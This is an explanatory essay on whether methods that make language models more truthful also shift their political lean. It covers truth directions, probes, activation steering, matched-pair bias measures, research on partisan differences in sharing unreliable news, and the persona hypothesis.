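# Does steering language models toward truth also steer them toward a political identity?

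## What does it mean to steer a model toward truth or toward a political identity?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), one at a time. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, which contains errors, myths and propaganda as well as accurate information. Developers therefore use further methods to make models more truthful, most of which use examples that someone has labelled true or false. Researchers have begun to ask whether these methods also change a model's politics.

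In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained models to score statements for truthfulness, using encyclopedia facts, science questions and obvious truths about everyday life. They removed the few political items that their audit found. When they then gave the models statements about subjects such as taxes, climate change and labour unions, the models usually scored the left-leaning ones higher. It is not obvious why training on plain facts would produce a preference for left-leaning statements. Several explanations fit, and telling them apart requires some vocabulary.

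### Activations, probes and truth directions

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses the pair "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" because changing one word turns the true sentence into a false one.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token to summarise the text so far. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta used in many of the relevant experiments, has 32 layers. Each of its activations has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

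The next step is to record the activation at the full stop of each sentence and subtract one from the other. The two sentences share their subject and grammar, so those contributions largely cancel, and what remains should relate to truth. Without the full stop, the last token is "star" or "planet", and Vicidomini found that the difference then partly reflects the identity of those two words.

A single pair proves little, since stars and planets differ in many ways. Over many pairs about capitals, currencies and chemical symbols, the quirks of each pair tend to average out. What is left is a truth direction: a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. The simplest recipe is

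d = μ_true − μ_false

where μ_true is the mean activation over the true statements and μ_false the mean over the false ones. This recipe has a history. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) showed that adding such a direction to the activations of LLaMA-2 models often made them label false statements as true.

To read a property off an activation, researchers train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier:

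p(h) = σ(θ · h)

Here h is the activation and θ is a vector of learned weights. The dot product θ · h multiplies the matching entries and adds them up, and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. Such probes do very well on plain facts. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (*Persona Perspectives*, 2026) used a language model to help write thousands of true and false statements based on Wikipedia articles about uncontroversial subjects. Their three kinds of probe sorted 94 to 99 percent of the held-out statements correctly.

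High accuracy does not show that a probe has found truth itself. Working with a small model, Vicidomini fitted an axis to affirmative sentences and then compared randomly chosen true and false statements along it. The true statement scored higher about 98 percent of the time among new affirmative sentences, but only about 8 percent of the time among sentences containing "not". An axis that tracked truth would not reverse like that. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that such axes might instead track whether two things are closely associated, as Beijing and China are. The two are associated in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China", but only the first sentence is true. The worry about politics is that an axis could similarly track group identity instead of truth.

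### Three ways of pushing a model toward truth

Activation steering acts on the model while it generates text. It adds a chosen direction to the activations:

h' = h + αd

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, d is the direction, and α is the strength of the push; a negative α pushes the opposite way. The remaining layers process the altered activation h' instead of h. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change. Strengths from different papers are not directly comparable because α has no common unit. Kozlowski and colleagues set it as a fraction of the activation's length and used 0.33, while earlier work measured it in standard deviations and used 15 or 20.

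Steering for truthfulness in its present form began with that earlier work. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) raised the Alpaca model's score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The score combines truthfulness with informativeness, because a model that answers every question with "I have no comment" never states a falsehood.

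Newer methods produce larger gains in truthfulness, but sometimes make the model worse at other tasks. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares several of them on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Inference-time intervention brought no gain (47.5 against 48.6 without steering), while the best method reached 67.8. Another method, ActAdd, raised the share of true answers from 51 to 68 percent, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 52 to 35 percent. This is called spillover, a change in one property caused by steering or training for another. Political spillover would be a change in the model's politics rather than its exam results.

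A line of algebra shows where spillover can come from. Let p be a direction along which some other property varies. After steering, the reading along p is

h' · p = h · p + α(d · p)

If d and p are at right angles, d · p is zero and steering toward truth does not change the reading. Otherwise, it changes the reading in proportion to α. Whether steering toward truth also shifts a model's politics therefore depends partly on the angle between the two directions, but also on how later layers transform the activation, which this formula ignores. Kozlowski and colleagues steered a model along one axis of meaning, such as soft–hard, while it rated words on another, such as good–bad. The overlap between the axes predicted the change in ratings fairly well, but far from perfectly.

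Fine-tuning on true answers, by contrast, changes the model's weights by continuing its training on a chosen set of questions and answers. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Alpaca on part of TruthfulQA and tested it on the rest. Truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent according to an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 percent according to human raters. The test questions had no factual connection to the training questions. For example, learning that blood type does not shape personality does not help a model answer a question about weather and climate. General practice at answering questions does not explain the improvement either, because fine-tuning on ordinary trivia produced none.

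Joshi and colleagues explain the transfer through personas. A persona is a kind of speaker, with its own beliefs and style, that a model infers or is told to be. They argue that accurate sources on the internet share features a model can detect, such as formality, and that fine-tuning on true answers moves the model toward that kind of speaker in general. A user can also set a persona directly, as Kozlowski and colleagues did with one-sentence instructions such as "Respond as an American liberal Democrat".

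It is unclear whether steering or fine-tuning works better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) cites an earlier finding that steering elicits honesty only weakly and that fine-tuning does better, but reports four settings in which honesty steering worked. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, so people who can reach a model only through a company's online service cannot use it.

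The remaining approach is to reward true answers. The model writes several answers to a question, each answer receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score often comes from a separate model called a reward model. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models. When the right answer is already known, a direct check can replace the reward model. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a check, giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong one.

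The training procedure compares each answer with the average of its group, so it matters that "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. If both scored −1, the model would learn nothing from a group with one of each, because neither would beat the average. With the zero, "I don't know" scores higher, and the model learns to prefer it to a wrong answer. On one benchmark, where the model had access to retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 percent and correct ones rose from 48.8 to 56.6 percent. After plain fine-tuning on correct answers, 49.3 percent of answers were still wrong, because the model went on guessing.

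These methods all rely on examples or questions with known answers. The labels do not specify what the true examples have in common, which may include more than being true.

### Position, membership and style

A text can be political in at least three ways. It can take a position on an issue, for instance that the minimum wage should rise. It can come from a member of a political group, such as a Democratic senator. And it can be written in the style of a political camp, with the vocabulary, tone and choice of authorities that its members favour. These properties usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

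A text's wording can suggest a political identity that its position does not. Every December, the Republican senator Rand Paul tweets "Happy Festivus", which links the text to a party without taking a position. Fulay and colleagues found a statement in their data that parents should be free to choose early childhood education in line with their values. This is a conservative argument for school choice, but they judged its style more typical of the left.

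In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, labelled by party, to find a partisan direction in activation space that separates text by members of the two parties. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) uses this direction to compute a score, s = h · ω, where h is an activation and ω is the partisan direction. Positive scores are Republican-leaning and negative ones Democratic-leaning. The labels record only party membership, but steering along the direction could change the position the model took or the authorities it cited. When Tam gave the model the opening "Medicare for All would", it praised universal coverage when steered one way and wrote "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered the other. Given "Repealing Obamacare would", the model opposed repeal in both cases, but it quoted a Democratic politician when steered left and cited medical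 associations when steered right.

Some measures deliberately combine several properties in one rating. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a judge rates political lean by predicting whether liberal or conservative Americans would view a response more favourably. The judge is instructed to consider the position taken, the values emphasised and how congenial the conclusion is. This is a sensible way to predict how an audience will react, but it is less useful for finding out which property a truthfulness method has changed.

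### Measuring a lean with matched pairs

Political lean, in the sense used from here on, is the difference in how a model scores or endorses matched left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues had a language model write 13,855 pairs, each on a single topic and as similar as possible in style and length. One pair reads "Increase regulations on businesses to protect consumers and the environment" and "Reduce regulations on businesses to promote innovation and economic growth." A reward model scores every statement, and the lean is

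B = (m_L − m_R) / s

where m_L and m_R are the mean scores of the left and right statements and s is their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within each side. A positive B is a left lean and a negative B a right lean. Dividing by s allows comparison between models that score on different scales. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) also reads opinions from reward scores, as a way around the known problems of drawing opinions out of a chat model by asking it.

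The method depends on how well the left and right statements are matched. As a check, Fulay and colleagues had a small model classify their statements. On average, it gave the left statements a 0.81 probability of being liberal, but the right statements only a 0.65 probability of being conservative. Perhaps the right statements were less typical of their side, or perhaps the classifier was skewed. A second classifier, run on a smaller sample, showed a narrower gap in the same direction. Either way, we can conclude little from a small B.

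Chat models give answers rather than scores, so auditors compare their responses to matched requests. The AI company Anthropic has published assessments of political bias for each of its Claude models since February 2025, using paired prompts. *Clash of Languages* (2026) follows Anthropic's rubric, in which a judge compares the answers to matched requests, one for each side of a topic, and grades how far each answer complies and how much it hedges. Anthropic acknowledged, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Possible definitions include treating the two sides unequally and making errors that favour one side.

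### Three possible answers

Spillover is a change in lean, so the question is what happens to B, or a similar measure, when developers make a model more truthful.

Steering toward truth may improve how the model handles factual claims without changing its political lean. One would expect this if the truth direction and the partisan direction are nearly at right angles and the test statements express values more than facts.

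The lean may also move because some political claims are false. The contested statements in the experiments of Kozlowski and colleagues include the false claim that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 US election, which they expected conservatives to endorse more than liberals. If a truthfulness method works, the model should score this claim lower. Its measured lean will then shift left on a test with many such claims, and right on a test with many false claims popular on the left.

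The remaining possibility is that truth and group identity are linked in the model. If accurate text in the training data came more often from one political community, the model may have learned "true" partly as "what that group says", and steering it toward truth would also steer it toward the group's positions and style. This is entanglement, in which changing a model's handling of truth also changes its political lean for reasons other than the facts. Marks and Tegmark concede a version of the problem, since their simple statements cannot separate what is true from what is widely believed, or from what educated people believe. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible mechanism, using a toy model that formed a truth direction because true statements in its training text tended to appear near other true statements.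 Anything else that tends to appear near true statements might become linked to truth in the same way, and that could favour either side.

The explanations make different predictions. If facts drive the shift, it should appear on pairs with checkable claims and favour whichever side the evidence supports, while a pair about whether the state may ever execute a murderer should barely move. If entanglement drives it, the execution pair should shift too, and a true statement should score lower when rewritten in the style of the disfavoured group. Real statements rarely separate facts from values this clearly. One left-leaning item in the matched pairs is the claim that investment in clean energy will create jobs and lead to a more sustainable future. This is part forecast and part value judgement, so a higher score after truth training would fit either explanation. More than one answer can also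 hold for the same model, which could show no spillover on the death penalty, a fact-driven shift on climate and entanglement on unions.

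## Does the accuracy of online content differ between political groups and communities?

Entanglement requires accurate writing in the training text to come more often from one political community than from another. Researchers have mostly studied whether it does on American social media since 2016. They usually find that conservative users and communities share more unreliable news than liberal ones. The size of the gap varies a lot, though, and depends partly on who rates the news and which items they rate.

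### Rating news sites

Checking millions of posts one at a time is impractical, so most studies rate the website that a post links to. They use the site's general reliability, called source quality, as a stand-in for the post's accuracy.

For *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (2025), Mosleh, Allen and Rand collected 10,966,502 posts with news links from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn, most of them from January 2024. They took quality scores from a list of 11,520 domains, which combines six sets of ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics into one score between 0 and 1 for each domain. Reuters and the BBC score near 1, Fox News near 0.5, Breitbart near 0.25 and Infowars near 0. To measure political lean, they asked the language model GPT-4o to rate each domain from −5 (favours Democrats or liberals) to 5 (favours Republicans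 or conservatives), and checked its answers against older measures.

They then averaged the lean and quality of the news shared on each platform. The correlation was −0.929, meaning that platforms whose news leaned further right tended to have lower-quality news. This is close to the strongest correlation possible, but it is based on only seven platforms, and the usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval from about −0.59 to −0.99. People also choose their platforms, and some of the right-leaning ones attract users who reject the moderation rules elsewhere. Comparing users of the same platform is more informative. On each of the seven, conservative users shared lower-quality news than liberal users did. However, users of the right-leaning platforms shared more high-quality right-leaning sources than users elsewhere did.

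In the same data, popularity is a poor guide to quality on either political side. A user's links to the lowest-quality sites drew about 7 percent more likes and reshares than the same user's links to the highest-quality sites. The lowest-quality links drew more engagement on all seven platforms, including Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. Much of the difference came from weak engagement with well-known outlets such as the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, rather than from unusually high engagement with the worst sites. High-quality news was still far more common overall.

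Reddit is divided into communities, each with its own subject and members, so it allows a finer comparison than one between whole platforms. In *Political Bias and Factualness in News Sharing*, Weld, Glenski and Althoff (2021) extracted 559 million links posted there between January 2015 and August 2019, about 35 million of them to news sites. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent service that scores sites separately for political bias and factualness. Of the news links, 53 percent went to centre-left sites and 64 percent to sites with a "high" factual rating. There were about 22 links to extreme-right sites for every link to an extreme-left one.

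Weld and colleagues measured how communities received these links by dividing each link's score, roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes, by the average score in the same community. Links to sites with very low factual ratings scored below average in left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning communities, but right-leaning communities were 85 percent more accepting of them than the others.

This seems to conflict with the finding that low-quality links attract more engagement, but Mosleh, Allen and Rand compared posts by the same user, while Weld and colleagues compared links within a community. Weld and colleagues also suspect that part of the contrast with Twitter arises because Reddit users can vote a post down.

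Unreliable news on Reddit is also concentrated in a few communities. Only 109 communities, or 0.5 percent, accounted for 99 percent of potential views of extremely biased or very low factual content, where potential views means the number of subscribers when the link appeared. *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022) reports that about 75 percent of the news shared by users of r/The_Donald, a well-known forum for supporters of Donald Trump, came from outlets in the lower half of the factual scale. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023) reports that in communities with a lot of unreliable news, more of the interactions are between people of similar politics. The community a text comes from is therefore probably a better clue to its reliability than its broad political side.

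The gap between left and right may also come from what people choose to share rather than from what is available. *Susceptibility of Communities against Low-Credibility Content in Social News Websites* (2024) uses ratings from another company, Ad Fontes Media, in which extreme-left and extreme-right sites score about equally badly. Right-leaning Reddit users in the sample still had lower credibility scores. The paper's suggested explanation is that people in these communities shared far more extreme-right sources than extreme-left ones. The sample may exaggerate this imbalance, since many of its posts came from a single conservative community.

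Strong partisans on the left also share more unreliable news than moderates do. *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation* (Nikolov, Flammini and Menczer, 2020) analysed 15,056 Twitter accounts from June 2017. It scored each account's partisanship by the political audiences of the news sites it linked to, and its vulnerability to misinformation by the fraction of its links that went to low-quality sites. Vulnerability rose with partisanship among both left-leaning users (correlation 0.64) and right-leaning users (0.69). The difference between the two sides was clearer after adjusting for how closed each user's social circle was: vulnerability rose more steeply with partisanship on the right (slope 0.651) than on the left (0.435).

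Nikolov and colleagues kept only people who had shared at least one low-quality link, which removed 30 percent of active left-leaning users but only 5 percent of right-leaning ones, so the sample understates the overall difference between the sides. "Extreme bias" was also the most common of the labels that put a site on the low-quality list, so for both sides, some of the correlation between partisanship and low quality follows from the definition of low quality.

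### Are the raters biased?

Fact-checkers, journalists and academics may lean left, and may mark down right-wing sites for their politics. If so, the studies would measure the raters' views as much as the quality of the news.

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this with different raters in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, according to a summary by Mosleh (2024), *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. The gap could mean that Twitter treated conservatives unfairly, or that the two groups behaved differently.

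The team looked at each user's links from the month before the election to 60 news sites: the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). Eight professional fact-checkers rated the sites for trustworthiness, and so did politically balanced groups of laypeople. Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, describe how to compute a balanced rating:

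q = (q_D + q_R) / 2

Here q_D is a site's average rating among people who prefer the Democrats, and q_R is its average among people who prefer the Republicans. Each party's average counts for half, regardless of how many of its supporters took part.

The Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites, according to both the fact-checkers' ratings and the balanced ratings. It had still shared far more of them when only Republicans judged site quality. Left-wing bias seems unlikely to explain that result.

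Laypeople may also distrust a site simply because they have never heard of it, and changing the raters does not address problems with how the 60 sites were chosen. The study also does not show that Twitter's suspensions were fair. Mosleh and colleagues argue that a neutral rule against misinformation would affect one side more if that side shared more of it, but they do not rule out bias by the platform. Accounts in the Trump group also looked more like bots, so some may have been suspended for that rather than for sharing misinformation. The argument about neutral rules also matters for audits that use equal treatment as the standard for language models.

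### Rating single posts

Site ratings ignore posts without links, which are the majority, and treat everything on a site as equally reliable. Community Notes can avoid both problems. Users of X write short corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful each correction is. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's original name, introduced this "bridging" rule.

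The system works by trying to predict every rating. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the formula:

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The prediction r̂ is for user u's rating of note n, where 1 is "helpful", 0.5 is "somewhat helpful" and 0 is "not helpful". The constant μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u reflects how generous the user is, and i_n reflects how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The numbers f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a line. X infers these positions from the ratings alone, without asking users for their politics. It places people who rate the same notes alike close together, and the resulting line largely matches left and right. If a user and a note are on the same side, f_u · f_n is positive, which raises the predicted rating.

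X bases its decision mainly on i_n, which can favor a note with a smaller share of "helpful" votes. Suppose μ is 0.5, all users are equally generous, and each is at either +1 or −1 on the line. If 90 users at +1 rate a note "helpful" and 10 users at −1 rate it "not helpful," its average rating is 0.9. But placing the note at f_n = 0.5 explains every vote, so i_n is zero. If 70 percent of the users on each side rate another note "helpful" and the rest rate it "not helpful," its average is 0.7. The users' positions cannot explain why both sides like it, so its i_n is 0.2, higher than the first note's.

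X reinforces this when it fits the formula by penalising large values, with a penalty on i_n five times the penalty on the positions. The model therefore explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can, and attributes only the remainder to i_n, the note's general helpfulness. If most raters were Democrats who approved of any note against a Republican, the model would attribute their approval to f_n, the note's position, and the notes would stay unpublished.

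Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used this system to compare the parties. They collected 218,382 English-language notes that users had proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred each poster's party from the accounts the poster followed and, where necessary, from the poster's tweets. About 60 percent of the notes concerned posts by Republicans. Of these, 10.41 percent reached "helpful" status, compared with 6.78 percent of notes on posts by Democrats. Multiplying the two gaps gives the main result:

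(60.05 / 39.95) × (10.41 / 6.78) ≈ 1.50 × 1.54 ≈ 2.3

There were 13,658 helpful notes on posts by Republicans and 5,911 on posts by Democrats, or 2.3 times as many.

The ratio of 1.50 for proposed notes could have several explanations, such as more Democrats writing notes or Republicans posting more. Renault and colleagues did not measure the politics of the note-writers directly, but in a random sample of 474,394 tweets they found that Democrats posted more than Republicans, even after Elon Musk bought the platform. The ratio of 1.54 for success is harder to attribute to biased note-writers. If Democratic note-writers were targeting Republicans unfairly, raters from both sides should have accepted fewer of those notes, but they accepted more.

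The result depends somewhat on how researchers assign people to parties. Two methods that use only the accounts a person follows gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1. The result also varies by subject, with Republicans writing 82 percent of the flagged posts on health and 64 percent of those on the economy.

### Weak points of Community Notes

These data include a post only if someone wrote a note about it, so the flagged posts are a selected sample. False claims that nobody challenges are missing, and *Community Notes* (2025) points out that bridging does not address these omissions. A proposed note also does not show that a post was misleading. Users proposed 1,011 notes on posts by Joe Biden, and only 13 reached "helpful" status.

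The raters are also far from representative of X's users. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found that about 20 percent of raters supply 80 percent of the ratings, and that the most active are more polarised than the rest. They ran X's own code with different sets of raters and found that a few dozen very active people often determined whether a note appeared. In simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm was highly accurate when every user rated every note. It also worked better when users tended to rate notes from the opposing side. Real users choose what to rate, so the bridging rule reduces the effect of partisan raters but doesn't remove it.

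*References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025), a study of 41,128 notes, suggests that the raters do not simply favour the left. Among notes with rated sources, about 52 percent cited left-leaning ones and 14 percent right-leaning ones, so note-writers do rely more on the left-leaning press. But raters marked notes down slightly for citing biased sources of either kind, by 1.29 percent for left-leaning sources and 0.60 percent for right-leaning ones. Raters who favoured the left should have penalised right-leaning sources more.

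Another limitation is that people disagree about more than left-right politics. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings with two positions for each user instead of one. The second position seemed to reflect trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press, and was largely independent of left and right. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided the political sides, X published 71.5 percent of those near the middle of the trust scale but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from the middle. X's published notes therefore probably miss many disputes about whether to believe official sources. It is unclear whether this makes the gap between the parties look larger or smaller.

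Fact-checks of what public figures say offer another way to judge claims rather than sites. Mosleh and Rand used PolitiFact's verdicts to give 816 public figures and organisations a falsity score from 0 to 1, then averaged the scores of those each Twitter user followed. Users who were more conservative followed accounts with higher falsity scores. Users who followed such accounts also shared lower-quality news, as rated by fact-checkers and by balanced panels of laypeople, which suggests that site ratings do capture something about the accuracy of claims. Mosleh and Rand originally stated in the abstract that ideological extremity was linked to more exposure to misinformation only among conservatives. They withdrew that statement in an *Author Correction* (2022) because the link also exists among liberals, though it is much weaker. PolitiFact chooses which statements to check, so the statements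 it checks are also a selected sample.

Site ratings, Community Notes and PolitiFact verdicts have different faults, so their agreement is some evidence for the result they share. But the studies are less independent than they may appear, because Mosleh and Rand co-wrote the seven-platform, suspension, Community Notes and PolitiFact studies, and *Birdwatch* acknowledges Rand as a member of its advisory board. Other teams studied Reddit and the 2017 Twitter accounts and reached broadly similar conclusions.

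### Belief and the supply of news

What people share can differ from what they believe. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, studied belief directly. He drew 80 political news items at random from Google News and three fact-checking sites, of which 49 were true and 31 false. He asked 1,393 Americans to rate the accuracy of eight items each on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey measured truth discernment and bias separately. Truth discernment is how much more a person believes true items than false ones. The predicted difference was 1.13 points for extremely liberal respondents and 0.6 for extremely conservative ones. Clemm von Hohenberg defines bias as how much more a person believes news that suits their own side. The liberals showed more of it, while whether news suited their side made no detectable difference to the most conservative respondents. He describes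 both gaps as modest.

The false items in the study's sample suited conservatives more often than liberals. The sample was designed to resemble the real supply of news, and earlier research had found more misinformation aimed at conservatives. When the items were rebalanced so that falsehoods suited each side equally often, the differences between conservatives and liberals in discernment and bias tended to disappear. This suggests that conservatives may be no worse at judging news in general, but may face more falsehoods that appeal to them.

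A study can find a difference between parties with one set of headlines and no significant difference with another, equally reasonable set. Clemm von Hohenberg reanalysed an earlier experiment in which Democrats had distinguished true from false headlines better than Republicans. The experiment used 24 headlines, balanced by truth and by political side. He repeatedly drew 16 of them at random, keeping the balance, and Democrats did significantly better in only 49.2 percent of the draws.

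His own sample is also limited. Fact-checkers had chosen to examine all 31 of the false items, because every item from Google News was true. The news also came from a single nine-month period in 2019 and 2020.

Exposure may explain part of the gap in sharing, since people can only share what they see. Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, found that conservatives discussing Covid-19 on Twitter were more likely both to see and to share misinformation. *Misinformation is a problem for political extremes, more so for conservatives* reports that people who saw hardline liberal content also saw more misinformation.

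A language model trained on posts learns from what people wrote, so the accuracy of those posts matters more than how well people can judge accuracy. A gap between political groups that vanishes in a balanced survey can therefore still be present in the training text. But posts are only part of that text, and the political make-up of the books, encyclopedias and scientific papers in it matters too.

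### Outside the United States

Most of this evidence is American, and the pattern looks different in other countries. *Social Media Sharing by Political Elites* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2022) collected tweets by members of the US Congress and the German and British parliaments from January 2016 to March 2022. It checked each link against ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites from 0 to 100, and counted sites below 60 as untrustworthy. The table gives the share of rated links that went to untrustworthy sites.

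| Country | Main party on the right | Main party on the left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Republicans, 3.87% | Democrats, 0.42% | 3.45 points |
| Germany | CDU/CSU, 0.19% | SPD, 0.03% | 0.16 points |
| United Kingdom | Conservatives, 0.23% | Labour, 0.05% | 0.18 points |

The gaps in how often political groups linked to untrustworthy sites are fairly similar as ratios, at about 9 to 1 in the United States, 6 to 1 in Germany and 5 to 1 in the United Kingdom. But the German and British ratios are based on very few untrustworthy links, so a few more or fewer could change them considerably. In percentage points, the American gap is around 20 times as large as either of the others. The German and British conservatives also linked to untrustworthy sites less often than the American Democrats did.

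Germany's far-right AfD is an exception. Its share of untrustworthy links was 8.8 percent in 2016–2018 and 6.8 percent in 2020–2022, higher than the Republicans' share in either period. Germany's far-left parties also shared more untrustworthy links than its centrist parties. In these parliaments, a party's distance from the centre may matter more than whether it is on the right.

The American gap has also grown much larger recently. Between 2016–2018 and 2020–2022, the share of Republicans' links that went to untrustworthy sites rose from 2.4 to 5.5 percent, while the Democratic share stayed at 0.4 percent. Lasser and colleagues found the same trend with a separate list of unreliable sites. NewsGuard covers only about half of the links that politicians posted, and very few German-language sites, so the comparison between countries is rougher than the one over time.

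There is some evidence of a wider pattern. Mosleh and colleagues found links between conservatism and sharing low-quality content in seven further datasets, covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023. But the correlation is much stronger in one country and period, so it should not be treated as a permanent fact about left and right. Training data made up mainly of American text from the past decade would reflect it more strongly than older or more international data.

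### Single claims and single people

The correlation of −0.929 is across platforms, so it is weak evidence about any one user. In Congress, about 96 percent of rated links from Republicans and more than 99 percent of those from Democrats went to sites that NewsGuard considers trustworthy, so the parties are much more alike than the ratio of 9 to 1 might suggest.

If both parties had posted the same number of rated links, Republicans would have posted about 90 percent of the untrustworthy ones (3.87 / (3.87 + 0.42) ≈ 0.90). An untrustworthy link would therefore be strong evidence that its poster was a Republican, but knowing that the poster was a Republican would raise the chance of an untrustworthy link only to about 4 percent.

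The Community Notes data have a similar structure. Democrats wrote 30 percent of the flagged posts, and about nine in ten of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts never reached "helpful" status. Nudo and colleagues broke down the same data and found proposed notes on 18,251 Republican accounts and 20,889 Democratic ones. Republicans therefore received more proposed notes overall because they received more per account, about seven compared with four for Democrats.

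A group's average accuracy also doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true. An unreliable site can report a real event, Reuters can make a mistake, and a claim is equally true whether a Democrat or a Republican posts it.

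## How could a model come to link truth with group identity?

Nobody labels internet text as true or false before training a language model on it. Yet probes can classify statements as true or false from a model's activations quite well, so the model must have learned some signal that correlates with truth. There are two main accounts of that signal. In one, the model infers what kind of speaker wrote a text, including how truthful that speaker is. In the other, the model compares the text with what it has already learned. Political identity is also a trait of speakers, so a link between truth and political identity is more plausible under the first account.

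### The persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues begin with the problem of conflicting sources. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention writes that most studies suggest Covid vaccines are safe, while InfoWars writes that DNA contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. A model that only reproduced its training text would give whichever answer was more common, whether or not it was true.

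Their hypothesis treats each text as the result of two steps:

θ ~ p(θ | λ), then x ~ p(x | θ)

Here λ is a persona, θ is a particular source with its own beliefs and style, and x is the text it writes. The BBC and the New York Times would share a persona because they agree on many facts and write in similar ways. To predict text well, a model has to infer the source from the wording so far, infer the persona from the source, and then predict what such a source would write next. This works even for subjects the model has never seen that source write about.

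No source is right about everything, so the model has to group sources that are accurate about different topics. It can do this only if they share a feature it can detect. Suppose a health agency is right about vaccines and an astronomy magazine is right about planets. If both write formally and cite evidence, the model can group them and then predict that a third formal source will be right about inflation.

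A model could group sources by formality, which is fairly harmless, but it could also group them by political community. If most of the accurate sources in the training text leaned one way, politics would help the model predict accuracy. Joshi and colleagues don't study this case, but they acknowledge that they don't know which features define the truthful group, and that the features could be spurious.

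### Testing the hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model's activations can predict, before it answers, whether the answer will be truthful. They recorded Alpaca's activations as it processed questions from TruthfulQA and trained a probe on them to make this prediction. The best probe reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65 percent. Its predictions improved as Alpaca processed more of the question, and they beat chance in five of the six largest question categories, so topic alone does not explain the result.

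The probe did only modestly better than guessing. Its accuracy peaked at around 70 percent, while always guessing "untruthful" would be right about 61 percent of the time, because Alpaca answered only about 39 percent of test questions truthfully. The probe may also have detected false assumptions in the questions rather than a persona. Many TruthfulQA questions are worded as if a myth were true, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that the activations may encode this assumption.

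In the second test, fine-tuning on true answers raised the share of truthful answers on unrelated questions from 39 to 74 percent, while fine-tuning on false answers cut it to 10 percent. Truthfulness also improved in whole categories that the researchers had left out of training, and a fifth of the data worked as well as four-fifths. This fits the idea that fine-tuning selects a persona the model already has, since learning new facts would take more examples and help only with those facts.

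Some of the transfer could come from a simpler habit of answering "no", though, because that is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, fine-tuning on false answers lowered the score from 54 to 31 percent, so the harm clearly carried over to new questions. Truthful fine-tuning raised the score only to 59 percent, and each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benefit may not have carried over.

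Neither test shows where a truthful persona would come from, so Joshi and colleagues built a small artificial setting in which they controlled the training data. They invented arithmetic operators and gave each one a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning (addition) and 1 under its false meaning (subtraction). Each line of training text named an agent and gave one of that agent's equations.

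In one version of the training data, two agents used the true meaning at least 80 percent of the time for each operator, and two others used it at most 20 percent of the time, which gave the data a truthful cluster. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent was reliable in general. The researchers trained a small model on each version, then trained probes to predict whether the model's answers would be truthful. When tested on operators they had not seen, the probes did better and their results varied much less if the data had a truthful cluster.

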